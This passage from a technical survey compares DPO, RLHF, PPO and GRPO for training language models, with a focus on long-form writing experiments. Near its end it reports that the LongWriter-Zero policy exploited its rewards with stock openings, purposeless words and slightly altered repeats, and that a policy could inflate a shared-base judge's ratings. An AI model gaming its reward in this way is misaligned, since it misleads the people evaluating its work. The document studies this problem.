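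Two experiments tested this by making writing about as easy as judging. In the first, the models wrote summaries of only two words, which are almost as simple to write as to judge. Online DPO improved on offline DPO by at most about one percentage point. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written summary appear in the model's summary in the same order. A judge would need to know the human-written summary to score by this measure, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Online DPO did not improve on offline DPO in this experiment.

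The two-word experiment is ambiguous, because two-word summaries are also too short for much exposure bias. The ROUGE-L experiment is stronger evidence, because the model still trained on its own summaries but gained nothing from them when the reward was hard to learn. Fresh samples therefore seem to help only if the reward model can score them accurately.

This also suggests a common explanation for the experiments, in which the reward model captures what can be learned from the preference pairs and fresh samples let training apply it to the text the policy currently writes. Offline DPO fell far behind in the experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, where it had the reward model's labels but no fresh samples.

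### When the reward model or the policy is too weak

Swamy and colleagues' proof assumes that the networks can represent the right answer. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) removed that assumption in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They measured success by the true reward minus the KL penalty. They also assumed unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so in their analysis RLHF always finds the best available policy for its reward model.

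| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy network represent the best policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both find the best policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well as RLHF, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Either can win |

DPO outperforms RLHF in the third row because it learns from the preferences directly, while RLHF optimises for a distorted reward that even a perfect policy network cannot correct. If the reward and policy networks are both too weak but can represent exactly the same rewards, RLHF and DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

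If the policy is the only model that is too weak, online DPO may not close the gap. Shi and colleagues constructed a case in which online DPO produced the same policy as offline DPO, even with a specially designed sampling method. Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO roughly matched GRPO, which suggests that this limit did not matter much in their tasks.

Shi and colleagues tested the theory on safety data with a small GPT-2 model. RLHF beat DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers, and DPO won when they limited the reward model instead. Their theory assumes that online DPO receives true preference labels for its new samples. In practice, these labels usually come from a reward model, so a poor one would harm online DPO as well as PPO.

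A policy is also harder to represent than a reward function. A reward model has to score only finished texts, while a policy needs a value for every token along the way. For a token before the end, that value is

q = β log(average of e^(q_next/β) over the reference model's next tokens)

and for the last token it is the reward itself. Suppose β is 1 and an opening can lead to a good ending with a reward of 2 or a bad one with a reward of 0. If the reference model writes each ending half the time, the opening is worth 1.43. If it writes the good ending only 10% of the time, the opening is worth 0.49. The rule for judging endings is the same in both cases, but the policy has to learn a different value for the opening.

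This difference can make DPO need more data. Shi and colleagues analysed completions of two tokens, each described by d features. The reward for the first token depends on only k of these features, but the token's value also depends on what is likely to follow, which can involve all d. The table shows how the error in predicted reward differences shrinks with the number of preference pairs, n. The last column uses d = 10,000, k = 10 and n = 1,000,000, and leaves out unknown constants.

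| Method | Error bound | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model limited to k features | k log d / n | 0.00009 |
| Reward model with a penalty on large weights | √(k log d / n) | 0.0096 |
| DPO | d / n | 0.01 |

The first method looks about a hundred times as accurate as DPO, but it is impractical to compute because there are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose 10 features out of 10,000. The second method is practical to compute, but its bound is almost the same as DPO's.

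These figures are upper bounds, so DPO might do better than 0.01. Shi and colleagues proved that it cannot beat d/n by more than a constant factor, but their proof requires n to be at least of the order of d², which is 100 million pairs in this example. With that many pairs, the bounds are 0.0000009 for the first method, 0.00096 for the second and 0.0001 for DPO. Only the first method therefore has a proven advantage over DPO, and it is impractical at this scale.

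The advantage also depends on how few features matter. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that an effective reward model can use 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. For d = 10,000, that is 420 to 750 features instead of 10. With a million pairs, the best reward-model bound would then be 0.004 to 0.007, not far below DPO's 0.01.

In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, an ordinary reward model still predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward, especially when data was scarce. But the theorem covers only two-token completions and does not extend directly to longer ones, so it cannot show how the gap changes over thousands of tokens.

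### How DPO can prefer the wrong answer

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* shows what can go wrong when the policy network is too limited. Statisticians call an estimator misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the truth. The example has three completions, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives them probabilities in the proportions

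e^θ : e^(−θ) : 1

θ starts at zero, where A, B and C are equally likely. Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely, so the policy cannot make both A and B more likely than C.

Suppose annotators compared A with C far more often than any other pair. They usually preferred A, so DPO raises θ to fit those comparisons. With β at 10, θ ends up near 0.1. The probability of B, the best completion, falls from 33.3% to 30.1%, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.97. If annotators had mostly compared A with B, DPO would have lowered θ to about −0.05 and raised the average reward to 2.02.

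The failure occurs even with unlimited data and perfect training, and the reference model assigns a reasonable probability to all three completions. The cause is therefore not noisy labels, missing comparisons or likelihood displacement. RLHF with an accurate reward model would lower θ regardless of how often annotators had compared each pair, because it adjusts θ according to the effect on average reward.

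Real preference data for stories could be unbalanced in a similar way. If most pairs contrast a dull story with a vivid one, and few contrast a consistent story with an inconsistent one, DPO may make stories more vivid but less consistent. A reward model can have the same problem, because it also learns little from rare comparisons.

The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to each completion's implicit reward. These numbers account for the part of the preferences that the policy cannot represent, and a penalty stops them from accounting for the rest. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 25.4% of a set of difficult exam questions before training on UltraFeedback, 27.1% after training on it with DPO, and 39.3% after training on it with AuxDPO. The researchers compared AuxDPO with other offline methods but not with PPO.

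### Putting a reward model into offline training

If much of the gap comes from the reward model, offline training might recover some of it by using one. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, first train a reward model on the preference pairs. They then replace DPO's all-or-nothing labels with the reward model's probabilities. If the reward model predicts that annotators prefer the chosen completion with probability p, the new target is

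t = α + (1 − α)p

and the loss for the pair is

L = −t log σ(g) − (1 − t) log σ(−g)

where g is the difference between the two implicit rewards. With α = 0.5 and p = 0.7, the target is 0.85. DPO keeps pushing the gap wider for every pair, but this loss stops once the policy reaches the target. The method, DP3O, therefore treats a close call differently from a clear win without generating any new text.

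The experiments compared DP3O with three rounds of iterative DPO, using Pythia 2.8B and the HH-RLHF conversations. A larger reward model served as both annotator and judge. The table shows the average of the win rates against the SFT model and against the dataset's chosen answers. The second and third rows show results with some of the preference labels reversed.

| Reversed labels | DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO |
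|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

With clean labels, DP3O closed half the gap between DPO and iterative DPO, so the reward model explains part of iterative DPO's advantage even without fresh samples. The rest comes from new text or the labels on it. DP3O did worse when the teacher was a DPO policy's implicit reward instead of a separate reward model, so the quality of the teacher's probabilities mattered as well as the softer labels.

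Zhang and colleagues also explain why a reward model might learn faster. If the true preference function is among F candidate functions, the expected error of the best-fitting one is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

2 log(F/δ) / n

With 10,000 pairs and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.003 for a million candidates and 0.028 for 10⁶⁰. A policy can represent a richer set of preferences than a reward model of the same size, because it outputs a probability for every token rather than a single score. In one test, DPO memorised randomly reversed labels, but the reward model could not.

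Relying on a reward model is risky when it is trained on bad labels. With 45% of the labels reversed, three rounds of iterative DPO left the model far worse than before. In each round, the model was trained on the reward model's errors and then generated new text, which the same reward model scored wrongly. DP3O was safer because it kept the original completions and its probabilities still reflected uncertainty. Labels for long stories may also be noisy, because annotators can tire or miss a contradiction between distant chapters.

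### Is coherence easier to judge than to write?

Swamy and colleagues predict that online training's advantage will grow on problems that require longer-range planning. They mention multi-turn conversations and AI agent tasks, but not stories. Their prediction applies to long-form coherence only if judging coherence is easier to learn than producing it. None of these experiments compared how hard the two are to learn for long text, so whether judging is easier can only be inferred.

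Contradictions do seem easier to detect than to avoid. If a story names a dog 50 times and the writer has a 99% chance of getting the name right each time, the whole story has only a 61% chance of being consistent. A judge can prefer a consistent story without catching every mistake in the other one. If a story contains three contradictions and the judge has a 50% chance of noticing each, it has an 88% chance of noticing at least one. The writer also has to choose an opening before knowing how the story will end, while the judge reads the finished text.

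Repetition and early stopping are even easier to detect. A program can count repeated sentences or missing chapters, but to avoid these faults, a model has to keep track of what it has written and how much of its plan remains. A reward model could learn these checks from relatively few preference pairs, and online training would then apply them to whatever the policy writes.

Judging long text can be easier than writing it but can still be too hard for a particular reward model. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.2 barely beat chance at judging long creative texts when it had no scoring guide. A story with 300 factual statements also contains 44,850 pairs of statements that could conflict, and doubling its length roughly quadruples that number.

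Judging a text's structure may be nearly as hard as producing it. To decide whether a report's sections are in the best order, a judge may have to imagine a better order, which is much of the writer's task. The ROUGE-L experiment suggests that online training gains little in such cases.

The advantage of online training over offline DPO should therefore be largest for repetition, missing sections and simple contradictions. It should grow with the length of the text, as long as the whole text fits in the reward model's context. For subtler structural faults, the advantage may disappear. If the reward model does not detect a fault that human annotators notice, the analysis by Shi and colleagues implies that offline DPO on the annotators' labels could do better than online training.

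## DPO applied to texts of thousands of words

In 2024, Bai and colleagues asked eight models for texts of up to 30,000 words, and none could write much more than 2,000. They traced the limit to supervised fine-tuning. When they trained GLM-4-9B on examples of at most 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words, its longest texts came to about 600, 900 and 1,800 words. A model that stops this early can't supply preference pairs for long writing, so the first DPO experiments also had to teach models to write at length.

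### LongWriter and Suri

To create long examples, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4o plan a text and then write it one paragraph at a time, with the earlier paragraphs in view. This produced 6,000 texts of 2,000 to 32,000 words. After SFT on these and 180,000 ordinary chat examples, GLM-4-9B could write between 10,000 and 20,000 words. However, GPT-4o sometimes restated earlier paragraphs in these texts. In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu and colleagues object more generally that synthetic examples often lack coherence and have a monotonous structure.

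For the DPO stage, the SFT model wrote four texts for each long-writing prompt. The researchers scored them for quality and for closeness to the requested length. They used the best text as the chosen response and a random one of the other three as the rejected response. This gave 4,000 long pairs, which they mixed with about 50,000 ordinary chat pairs. The table shows scores out of 100 on LongBench-Write, where GPT-4o judges quality.

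| Training | Length, all prompts | Quality, all prompts | Length, over 4,000 words | Quality, over 4,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on chat examples only | 48.1 | 77.1 | 0 | 71.9 |
| SFT with long examples | 78.6 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.3 |
| SFT with long examples, then DPO | 82.6 | 85.4 | 90.3 | 81.6 |

SFT provided most of the improvement in length and quality. DPO added about three points to overall quality, and human readers preferred the DPO model's text to the SFT model's 58% of the time.

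The quality gain came entirely from the Chinese half of the benchmark. On the English prompts, quality fell from 83.5 to 83.1 overall and from 77.4 to 75.7 for texts over 4,000 words. Since the benchmark has 60 prompts in each language, the averages imply that quality on the Chinese prompts rose from about 81 to 88. If DPO had made long text more coherent in general, quality should have risen in both languages.

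Bai and colleagues also tested whether their models' long texts were coherent. Two other language models predicted the texts token by token, and their predictions improved towards the end, which suggests that later passages build on earlier ones. But repetition would also make later passages easier to predict.

In *Suri*, released two months before *LongWriter*, Pham, Sun and Iyyer (2024) ruled out DPO for long text because preference labels were too hard to collect. Annotators would have to weigh many qualities at once across thousands of words. Their annotators took 20 to 25 minutes just to check a single text of about 4,000 words against a list of requirements.

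Their solution was to keep the text fixed and vary the prompt. They collected 20,000 human-written texts of roughly 2,000 to 5,000 words from books, fan fiction and websites. GPT-4 Turbo wrote an instruction for each text, with about ten requirements, and then a corrupted instruction that the text did not satisfy. The loss is adapted from ORPO, a relative of DPO that combines SFT with a preference term and needs no reference model:

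L = L_SFT − λ log σ(log[odds(y | x) / odds(y | x′)]), where odds = π / (1 − π)

Here y is the text, x the correct instruction and x′ the corrupted one. If the instruction makes no difference to the text's odds, the preference term is 0.69 before weighting by λ. If the correct instruction doubles the odds, the term falls to 0.41.

Pham and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, an open model whose answers had averaged about 1,100 tokens. The average rose to about 4,800 tokens with SFT and 5,100 with the new loss. In a human evaluation of 30 outputs, annotators preferred the model trained with the new loss for coherence 72% of the time. They often found repeated ideas, confusing plots and missing endings in the SFT model's texts.

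That is a larger human preference than LongWriter's DPO stage achieved, but annotators judged coherence only by how well a text integrated a particular requirement with the rest. The two models' training instructions also differed in format, with one requirement per instruction for the new loss and a varying number for SFT. The improvement can't have come from marking incoherent writing as bad, because the data contained no rejected texts.

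### One label for a whole story

LongWriter's DPO stage used one label for each pair of complete texts, which creates a counterpart to PPO's credit assignment problem. Suppose two stories have ten passages each, and each passage's contribution to the total score varies independently with a variance of 1. One story also has a contradiction that lowers its score by 1. Without the contradiction, the difference between their total scores would have a standard deviation of about 4.5, so the contradictory story loses only 59% of the time. In the other 41% of cases, DPO makes it more probable.

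If the two stories share their first nine passages and differ only in the tenth, the standard deviation falls to 1.4, and the story with the contradiction loses 76% of the time. The label is more accurate, and it applies specifically to the tenth passage. The shared opening also contains the facts that the tenth passage must respect, so the model learns which continuation fits them.

Training on long pairs can also reach a very low loss through a tiny change in style. *Deep-Reporter* (2026), a system for writing illustrated research reports, trained Qwen3-32B on 8,000 pairs averaging 6,946 tokens. With β at 0.1, the final loss was 0.024, which corresponds to an implicit reward gap of about 3.7. To produce that gap, the difference between the log-ratios has to change by only about 0.005 per token. The chosen examples came from a human-curated collection and the rejected ones from the model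 itself, so the model could have reached this loss mainly by learning the style of the curated examples.

*Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces part of the problem to the loss function. Ordinary DPO adds up the implicit reward over the whole completion before applying σ, which in effect treats every completion as having a length of one. The paper proposes applying the comparison to each prefix and then adding up the losses. Suppose the implicit reward gap is +5 for the first half of a story and −1 for the second. The ordinary loss is 0.02, so training has almost stopped. With a separate loss for each half, the total is 1.32, nearly all of it from the second half. But changing the loss doesn't create new labels, so a good passage in a rejected story still counts as bad.

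### How LongDPO builds its pairs

In *LongDPO*, Ping, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected a separate preference for each passage. They started from two models, based on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, that had already gone through SFT on LongWriter's examples. For 2,500 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, they built texts of up to four passages, each at most 2,048 tokens long, for a maximum of about 6,000 words. The larger Llama 3.1 70B acted as judge throughout.

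1. The small model writes four candidates for the next passage.
2. The judge rates each one from 1 to 5 on seven principles, including accuracy, logical consistency, minimal repetition and reading experience. The average is the passage's reward.
3. The software checks the candidates against a memory of facts from earlier passages and skips any that contradict it.
4. The best remaining candidate becomes the chosen passage, and another candidate, picked at random, becomes the rejected one.
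5. The search continues from a selected passage, and the judge adds its factual statements to the memory.

The procedure is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching set of options and uses the results to decide where to look next. It ranks passages for further exploration by

U = α√(2 ln(N / (1 + n))) + v

where v is the passage's average reward, n is the number of times the search has visited it, and N is the number of visits to the passage before it. The constant α controls how strongly the search favours unexplored options. With α = 1 and N = 4, a passage with a reward of 3.5 and one visit scores 4.68. An unvisited passage with a reward of 3.2 scores 4.87, so the search tries that one first.

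If an early passage says that a girl's dog is named Rex, the judge stores that statement in memory. The software splits each later candidate into 128-word pieces and finds those whose embeddings have a similarity of at least 0.8 to the statement's embedding. The judge then checks these pieces for a contradiction, such as the dog being called Max.

This check has two weaknesses for stories. The judge discards statements that conflict with its own knowledge, which prevents errors in reports but could also remove the rules of an invented world. The check also prevents a contradictory passage from being chosen without ensuring that it becomes the rejected one. If one of the four candidates has a contradiction, random selection from the three that weren't chosen makes it the rejected passage only a third of the time. The model may therefore learn nothing about contradictions from many of the pairs.

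Many of the chosen passages were also poor, because the small model had written nothing better. When a chosen passage had an average reward of 2.5 or less, the judge compared it with candidates that did better on particular principles and suggested improvements. The small model then rewrote the passage using up to three of these suggestions, and the new version became the chosen passage.

Training uses the loss

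L = −log σ(β log[π(c | x, p) / π_ref(c | x, p)] − β log[π(r | x, p) / π_ref(r | x, p)])

where p is the text so far, c is the chosen passage and r is the rejected one. This is the ordinary DPO loss for two texts that share the opening p, so the novelty is in the pairs, not in the formula. Shorter passages also keep the training signal alive for longer. The slight shift in style that reduced a pair's weight to 0.007 for two 5,000-token stories leaves it at 0.11 for two passages of 2,048 tokens.

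The prefixes are mostly the small model's own writing, which should reduce exposure bias. But the search is designed to keep contradictions out of them, so the model gets little training in recovering from its mistakes.

### Scores on the longest texts

Ping and colleagues mixed their passage pairs with UltraFeedback's ordinary pairs. For comparison, they trained the same models with ordinary DPO, using the best of four complete texts as the chosen text. The table shows LongBench-Write scores for English prompts that asked for 4,000 to 20,000 words. Coherence is one of the six ratings that make up quality.

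| Model and training | Length | Quality | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SFT | 80.8 | 79.2 | 84.5 |
| Llama, ordinary DPO | 81.1 | 80.9 | 77.1 |
| Llama, LongDPO | 88.3 | 85.1 | 85.4 |
| Qwen, SFT | 58.7 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Qwen, ordinary DPO | 60.9 | 78.8 | 83.3 |
| Qwen, LongDPO | 71.1 | 85.4 | 83.3 |

LongDPO improved quality by about six points for Llama and seven for Qwen, but hardly any of the gain came from coherence. Qwen's coherence rating was the same under all three methods, and Llama's was only 0.9 points higher with LongDPO than with SFT. Most of Llama's gain came from breadth and depth, which rose from 59.5 to 87.5.

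Llama's coherence appears to have fallen with ordinary DPO and recovered with LongDPO, but the sample is tiny. Almost all the scores are multiples of 2.08, as they would be if 12 texts were each rated from 1 to 5. The 8.3-point gap between the two methods would then equal four texts rated one point higher. The SFT model's 84.5 isn't a multiple of 2.08, so it may come from a different set of texts. Its length and quality scores are identical to those in *LongWriter*, which suggests that Ping and colleagues reused the published results.

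The results are clearer on LongGenBench, which tests whether a model follows a plan over a long text. At 16,000 tokens, the Llama model completed 46% of the required parts after SFT, 65% after ordinary DPO and 69% after LongDPO. Qwen already completed 99% after SFT and did not improve. In one test, a diary had to include a visit to a farmers' market in week 10 and every five weeks after that. The SFT model left out the week 15 visit, which the LongDPO model included.

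Human readers also compared LongDPO's texts with the SFT models' for consistency of theme, logic and facts. They preferred LongDPO's in 62% of comparisons and the SFT models' in 22%. This is the most direct evidence that LongDPO makes long text more coherent, although any two readers agreed only about 60% of the time. The readers did not compare LongDPO with ordinary DPO, so these results don't show that passage pairs work better than whole-text pairs.

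### Where the improvement came from

LongDPO differs from ordinary DPO in several ways, and Ping and colleagues tested some of them separately. The table shows quality scores for texts of 4,000 to 20,000 words. A chosen passage was rewritten if its reward was at or below the threshold.

| Version | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 80.9 | 78.8 |
| LongDPO without critiques | 79.5 | 80.2 |
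| Small model's own critiques, average of three thresholds | 81.4 | 78.2 |
| 70B model's critiques, threshold 2.0 | 80.2 | 82.6 |
| 70B model's critiques, threshold 2.5 | 85.1 | 85.4 |
| 70B model's critiques, threshold 3.0 | 80.6 | 81.5 |

The headline scores come from the best of the three thresholds. With Llama, LongDPO did slightly worse than ordinary DPO at the other two. Averaged over all three, LongDPO led by 1.0 point with Llama and 4.4 with Qwen. The Qwen figure is uncertain because the six ratings listed for ordinary DPO average 81.2, not the reported 78.8. If the ratings are correct, LongDPO's average lead with Qwen is 1.9 points.

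Without critiques, the tree search and passage pairs did worse than ordinary DPO for Llama and somewhat better for Qwen. Much of the improvement therefore seems to depend on the critiques, which came from a model about nine times as large. Ordinary DPO had no such help rewriting its chosen texts, so a fairer comparison would give both methods the same rewritten material.

Ping and colleagues trained models on the same data with and without the passage loss and tested them on LongGenBench. The passage loss raised every score by roughly one to two points. For Llama, the completion rate rose from 67.9% to 69.4%, a small gain compared with the jump from 46% after SFT. This suggests that passage pairs help but better training texts matter more.

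The evidence that the memory helps is less direct, because it comes from fact-checking tasks. These measure whether a model can check a statement against a source, not how often it contradicts itself in its own stories. Training without the memory lowered the Qwen model's accuracy on these tasks from 72.9% to 72.3%, and training with it raised accuracy to 73.7%.

The choice of judge adds further doubt, because GPT-4o rated the final texts on qualities similar to those the 70B model had rewarded during training, such as accuracy and reading experience. A model could raise its scores from both by learning what language models rate highly. In the *Suri* experiments, Pham and colleagues found that GPT-4o matched the human majority only 39% of the time when deciding whether a long text met a requirement fully, partly or not at all, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

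### Pairs of plans, drafts and chapters

A passage can read well and still lead the story towards a weak ending. In *SuperWriter*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) addressed this by judging early decisions on the finished texts they led to. Their model, based on Qwen2.5 7B, writes a plan, then a draft, then a revision. For each training prompt, it produced five plans, four drafts of each plan and three revisions of each draft, making 60 final texts. Another language model scored each final text three times.

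The researchers ranked the 60 texts and gave them rewards from −2 to +2. A draft's reward is the average over its three revisions, and a plan's is the average over its four drafts. They then used DPO to train the model on six pairs per prompt, two from each stage. If the final texts varied independently around their plan's true quality with a standard deviation of 1, the average of 12 would have a standard deviation of 0.29. A plan's label is therefore much less noisy than a comparison of two finished texts, but producing six pairs takes 180 ratings.

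DPO added very little to the final score. On WritingBench, which scores from 1 to 10, the original Qwen model averaged 7.43. SFT on finished texts alone raised this to 8.21, SFT on all three stages raised it to 8.47, and adding DPO raised it to 8.51. Wu and colleagues caution that the benchmark's critic is a fairly small model, so certain words or sentences may inflate its scores.

Developers still use DPO for writing. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes over 100,000 preference pairs for writing, instruction following and safety. The writing pairs come from the model's own answers, scored by a reward model. The report argues that an open-ended prompt has many good answers, so learning to tell better from worse is more useful than imitating one example. It reports particular success with length control, which matches LongWriter's results better than a claim about coherence would.

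Wu and colleagues list the lack of online reinforcement learning as a limitation of *SuperWriter*, and attribute it to the computation needed to generate long texts and score them with general-purpose reward models. Reusing pre-written openings can reduce that computation. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026), the initial model writes the first nine chapters of each story in advance. During training, the policy starts from one of these openings and writes only the next chapter. A judge scores that chapter's consistency out of 10, giving at most 4 if it contains an explicit contradiction. The judge ignores faults in earlier chapters unless the new one repeats them.

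## Reinforcement learning applied to texts of thousands of words

Most researchers who apply reinforcement learning to long writing use GRPO, which trains on fresh samples as PPO does but has no value network. Their experiments therefore test online training with a reward, not PPO specifically. In *Writing-RL*, however, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) ran both algorithms on the same task.

### LongWriter-Zero

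In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu and colleagues left out SFT. They started from Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba base model not yet trained to follow instructions, and gave it real user requests that called for long answers. The model wrote up to 14,000 tokens per answer and received three rewards.

The first reward was for length. Another language model estimated a suitable range of word counts for each request, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. A text within the range earned 1, and a shorter one earned its length divided by the lower limit, so a 1,350-word essay would earn 0.5 in this example. The reward fell gradually as texts went further above the range. The second reward came from a reward model built on Qwen2.5-72B and trained on human-labelled preference pairs. Its single score covered fluency, coherence and helpfulness. The third checked the answer's format and penalised repeated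 content.

A plain average would let the reward with the widest spread dominate. Wu and colleagues therefore normalised each reward within the group of texts written for the same prompt, and then averaged the advantages:

Â = (Â_length + Â_writing + Â_format) / 3

Suppose a story has a writing advantage of 1.2, a length advantage of −0.9 because it stops early, and a format advantage of 0. Its final advantage is the mean of the three, 0.1, so training hardly reinforces its good prose. Coherence counts for even less, because it is one of several qualities within the writing score. The researchers also set the KL penalty to zero, which removed one protection against over-optimisation.

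Arena-Write measures progress on 100 writing requests, 40 of which call for more than 2,000 words. Qwen2.5-72B compares each answer with those of six other models, and the results become Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. A lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected win rate of 64%.

Two additions to the basic training made a large difference. In one, the model wrote planning notes before its answer, and the judge received only the answer. In the other, the researchers first trained the base model on 30 billion more tokens, mostly from novels and other books. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same starting models on ordinary writing examples and the long texts from *LongWriter*.

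| Training | Arena-Write | WritingBench (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 964 | 8.08 |
| Reinforcement learning without planning | 668 | 8.04 |
| Reinforcement learning with planning | 1221 | 8.12 |
| Further pretraining, then SFT | 971 | n/a |
| Further pretraining, then reinforcement learning with planning | 1447 | 8.69 |

With planning, reinforcement learning beat SFT by 257 points when training started from the base model and by 476 when it followed further pretraining. On the usual Elo scale, these are expected win rates of 81% and 94%. Without planning, reinforcement learning scored 296 points below SFT. The SFT examples were finished texts without planning notes, so the comparison with planning changed both the training method and whether the model planned before writing. A fairer test would also have given the SFT model plans to imitate, which improved SFT in *SuperWriter*.

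The three models trained directly from the base model scored within 0.08 points of one another on WritingBench. Most of the final model's lead on that benchmark came with further pretraining. One per cent of the text used for that pretraining was planning samples from the earlier reinforcement learning run, so the final model's starting point already included some of that run's results.

The Arena-Write ratings may also favour reinforcement learning. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, which was also the base for the writing reward model, while the long SFT examples came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. A policy trained with that reward model could therefore get higher ratings from the judge without writing better. The judge's instructions list relevance, writing quality, creativity, detail and tone, but not whether the content contradicts itself, and they allow "properly justified repetition".

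Wu and colleagues checked their result with a different judge, GPT-4.1, on about 200 real requests. The final model won at least 62% of comparisons against each of six strong models, with ties counted as half a win. Three human annotators also preferred it to DeepSeek-R1 and the much larger Qwen3-235B, though they recorded more ties. These tests make it unlikely that the final model merely exploited one judge. They do not show that reinforcement learning beats SFT, because neither GPT-4.1 nor the annotators compared the final model with the SFT versions.

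The researchers also report that the policy exploited its rewards. It began stories with stock phrases such as "Early morning", added impressive words that served no purpose, and filled space with slightly altered copies of earlier passages. Stronger repetition checks reduced the copying but did not eliminate it. Repetition is the easiest fault for a program to count, but the length reward encouraged forms of it that the program missed.

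*POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026), an independent test on stories, found the same fault on a larger scale. It used GPT-5.4 to score stories from 17 models, subtracting penalties from merits. Human stories averaged 68.7. LongWriter-Zero averaged −27.1, and fell to −41.2 when the prompt asked for 8,000 to 12,000 words, because its stories ran on and were heavily repetitive. An 8-billion-parameter LongWriter model trained only with SFT scored −2.0. Literature was also LongWriter-Zero's weakest category on WritingBench, so its success with reports and business documents does not carry over to fiction.

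### Checking each request's requirements

A general quality score can miss what a particular request needs. *ACE-RL* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for a 3,000-word story about a struggling young couple with an ending in the style of O. Henry. A fluent story without a final ironic twist would not satisfy that request.

In their method, a large model turns each request into a checklist of about five questions, covering both what the user asked for and what the user would expect. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, reads each answer and marks every item as met (1), partly met (0.5) or not met (0). The reward is

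R = ½ × (R_length + average checklist mark)

The length reward is 1 if the answer is within 20% of the requested length. Beyond that, it is e^(−0.5(δ − 0.2)), where δ is the relative error in length. Suppose an answer meets three of five requirements, partly meets one and misses one. Its checklist average is 0.7, and at the right length its total reward is 0.85. If it is half the requested length but has the same checklist average, the total reward falls only to 0.78. That loss can still matter in GRPO if the other answers in the group score almost the same.

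The training set had 32,000 requests with an average target length of about 2,270 words. Chen and colleagues used GRPO without a KL penalty and capped answers at 8,192 tokens. They compared the checklist with SFT on LongWriter's examples and with GRPO using a general quality score from the same Qwen3-8B, which was prompted to give the score rather than trained as a reward model on preference pairs. The table shows WritingBench scores out of 100 and the share of Arena-Write comparisons won for three sizes of Qwen2.5.

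| Model and benchmark | Before | SFT | GRPO, general score | GRPO, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, WritingBench | 44.6 | 51.3 | 61.3 | 75.7 |
| 3B, WritingBench | 54.1 | 56.3 | 70.3 | 77.5 |
| 7B, WritingBench | 57.0 | 62.1 | 70.3 | 78.6 |
| 1.5B, Arena-Write | 3.4% | 18.2% | 30.2% | 47.8% |
| 3B, Arena-Write | 8.0% | 30.3% | 43.5% | 52.9% |
| 7B, Arena-Write | 15.6% | 41.9% | 43.7% | 58.3% |

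For the 7B model on Arena-Write, GRPO with a general score beat SFT by less than two percentage points, while the checklist added almost 15 more. The choice of reward therefore mattered more than the switch from SFT to reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues found that the general scores for answers in the same group were nearly equal, which leaves GRPO little to learn from. Checklist scores differed more within each group.

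Unlike LongWriter-Zero, these models did not depend on planning. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 64.4 to 76.9 on WritingBench when it answered directly, and from 69.3 to 79.9 when it reasoned first. It had learned to follow instructions before this training, which may explain why it could improve without planning.

WritingBench's criteria are also specific to each request, so the benchmark resembles the reward. Human raters preferred the checklist model to both its starting point and the general-score version, but they did not compare it with SFT. A checklist is also a limited test of coherence, because a story can pass the item for the O. Henry twist even if the couple's names change before the twist.

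Rewarding a model only for meeting requirements may leave its prose poor. In *RLMR* (2025), a Qwen2.5-32B model trained with only a constraint checker scored 83.9% on an instruction-following test but 5.73 for writing quality. With only a writing reward model, it scored 68.4% and 7.05. Combining the two signals worked better than using either alone.

### PPO and GRPO on the same writing task

Lei and colleagues started from models already trained with SFT on long writing. They collected 3,000 requests, each with quality-ranked answers from several strong models. During training, the policy wrote up to 10,000 tokens and a judge, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, compared the result with one of these reference answers. The policy earned 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Once the policy beat a reference, a better one replaced that reference.

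The PPO runs used λ = 1, so the comparison result counted in full for every token, however long the text. The value network began as a copy of the policy. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on WritingBench, on a creative-writing benchmark and on the quality half of LongBench-Write. One version received further SFT on the reference answers instead of reinforcement learning.

| Training | WritingBench | Creative writing | LongBench-Write quality | Average |
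|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 83.7 | 70.2 | 92.6 | 82.2 |
| More SFT, on the references | 84.2 | 68.9 | 92.9 | 82.0 |
| PPO | 87.2 | 73.2 | 93.1 | 84.5 |
| GRPO | 86.3 | 75.4 | 91.8 | 84.5 |

PPO and GRPO finished 0.02 points apart on average, so PPO's value network brought no overall benefit here. This makes it more reasonable to treat GRPO experiments as evidence about PPO, although the result comes from one model and one kind of reward.

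The experiment also gives a cleaner comparison with SFT than *LongWriter-Zero* does, because both methods used the same requests and reference answers. Training the model to compete with the references through PPO raised its average score, while more SFT on them did not. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, averaging 84.0 after the first SFT, 84.1 after more SFT and 87.3 after PPO. In a comparison on 100 requests, human readers also preferred the PPO models to the best SFT competitors.

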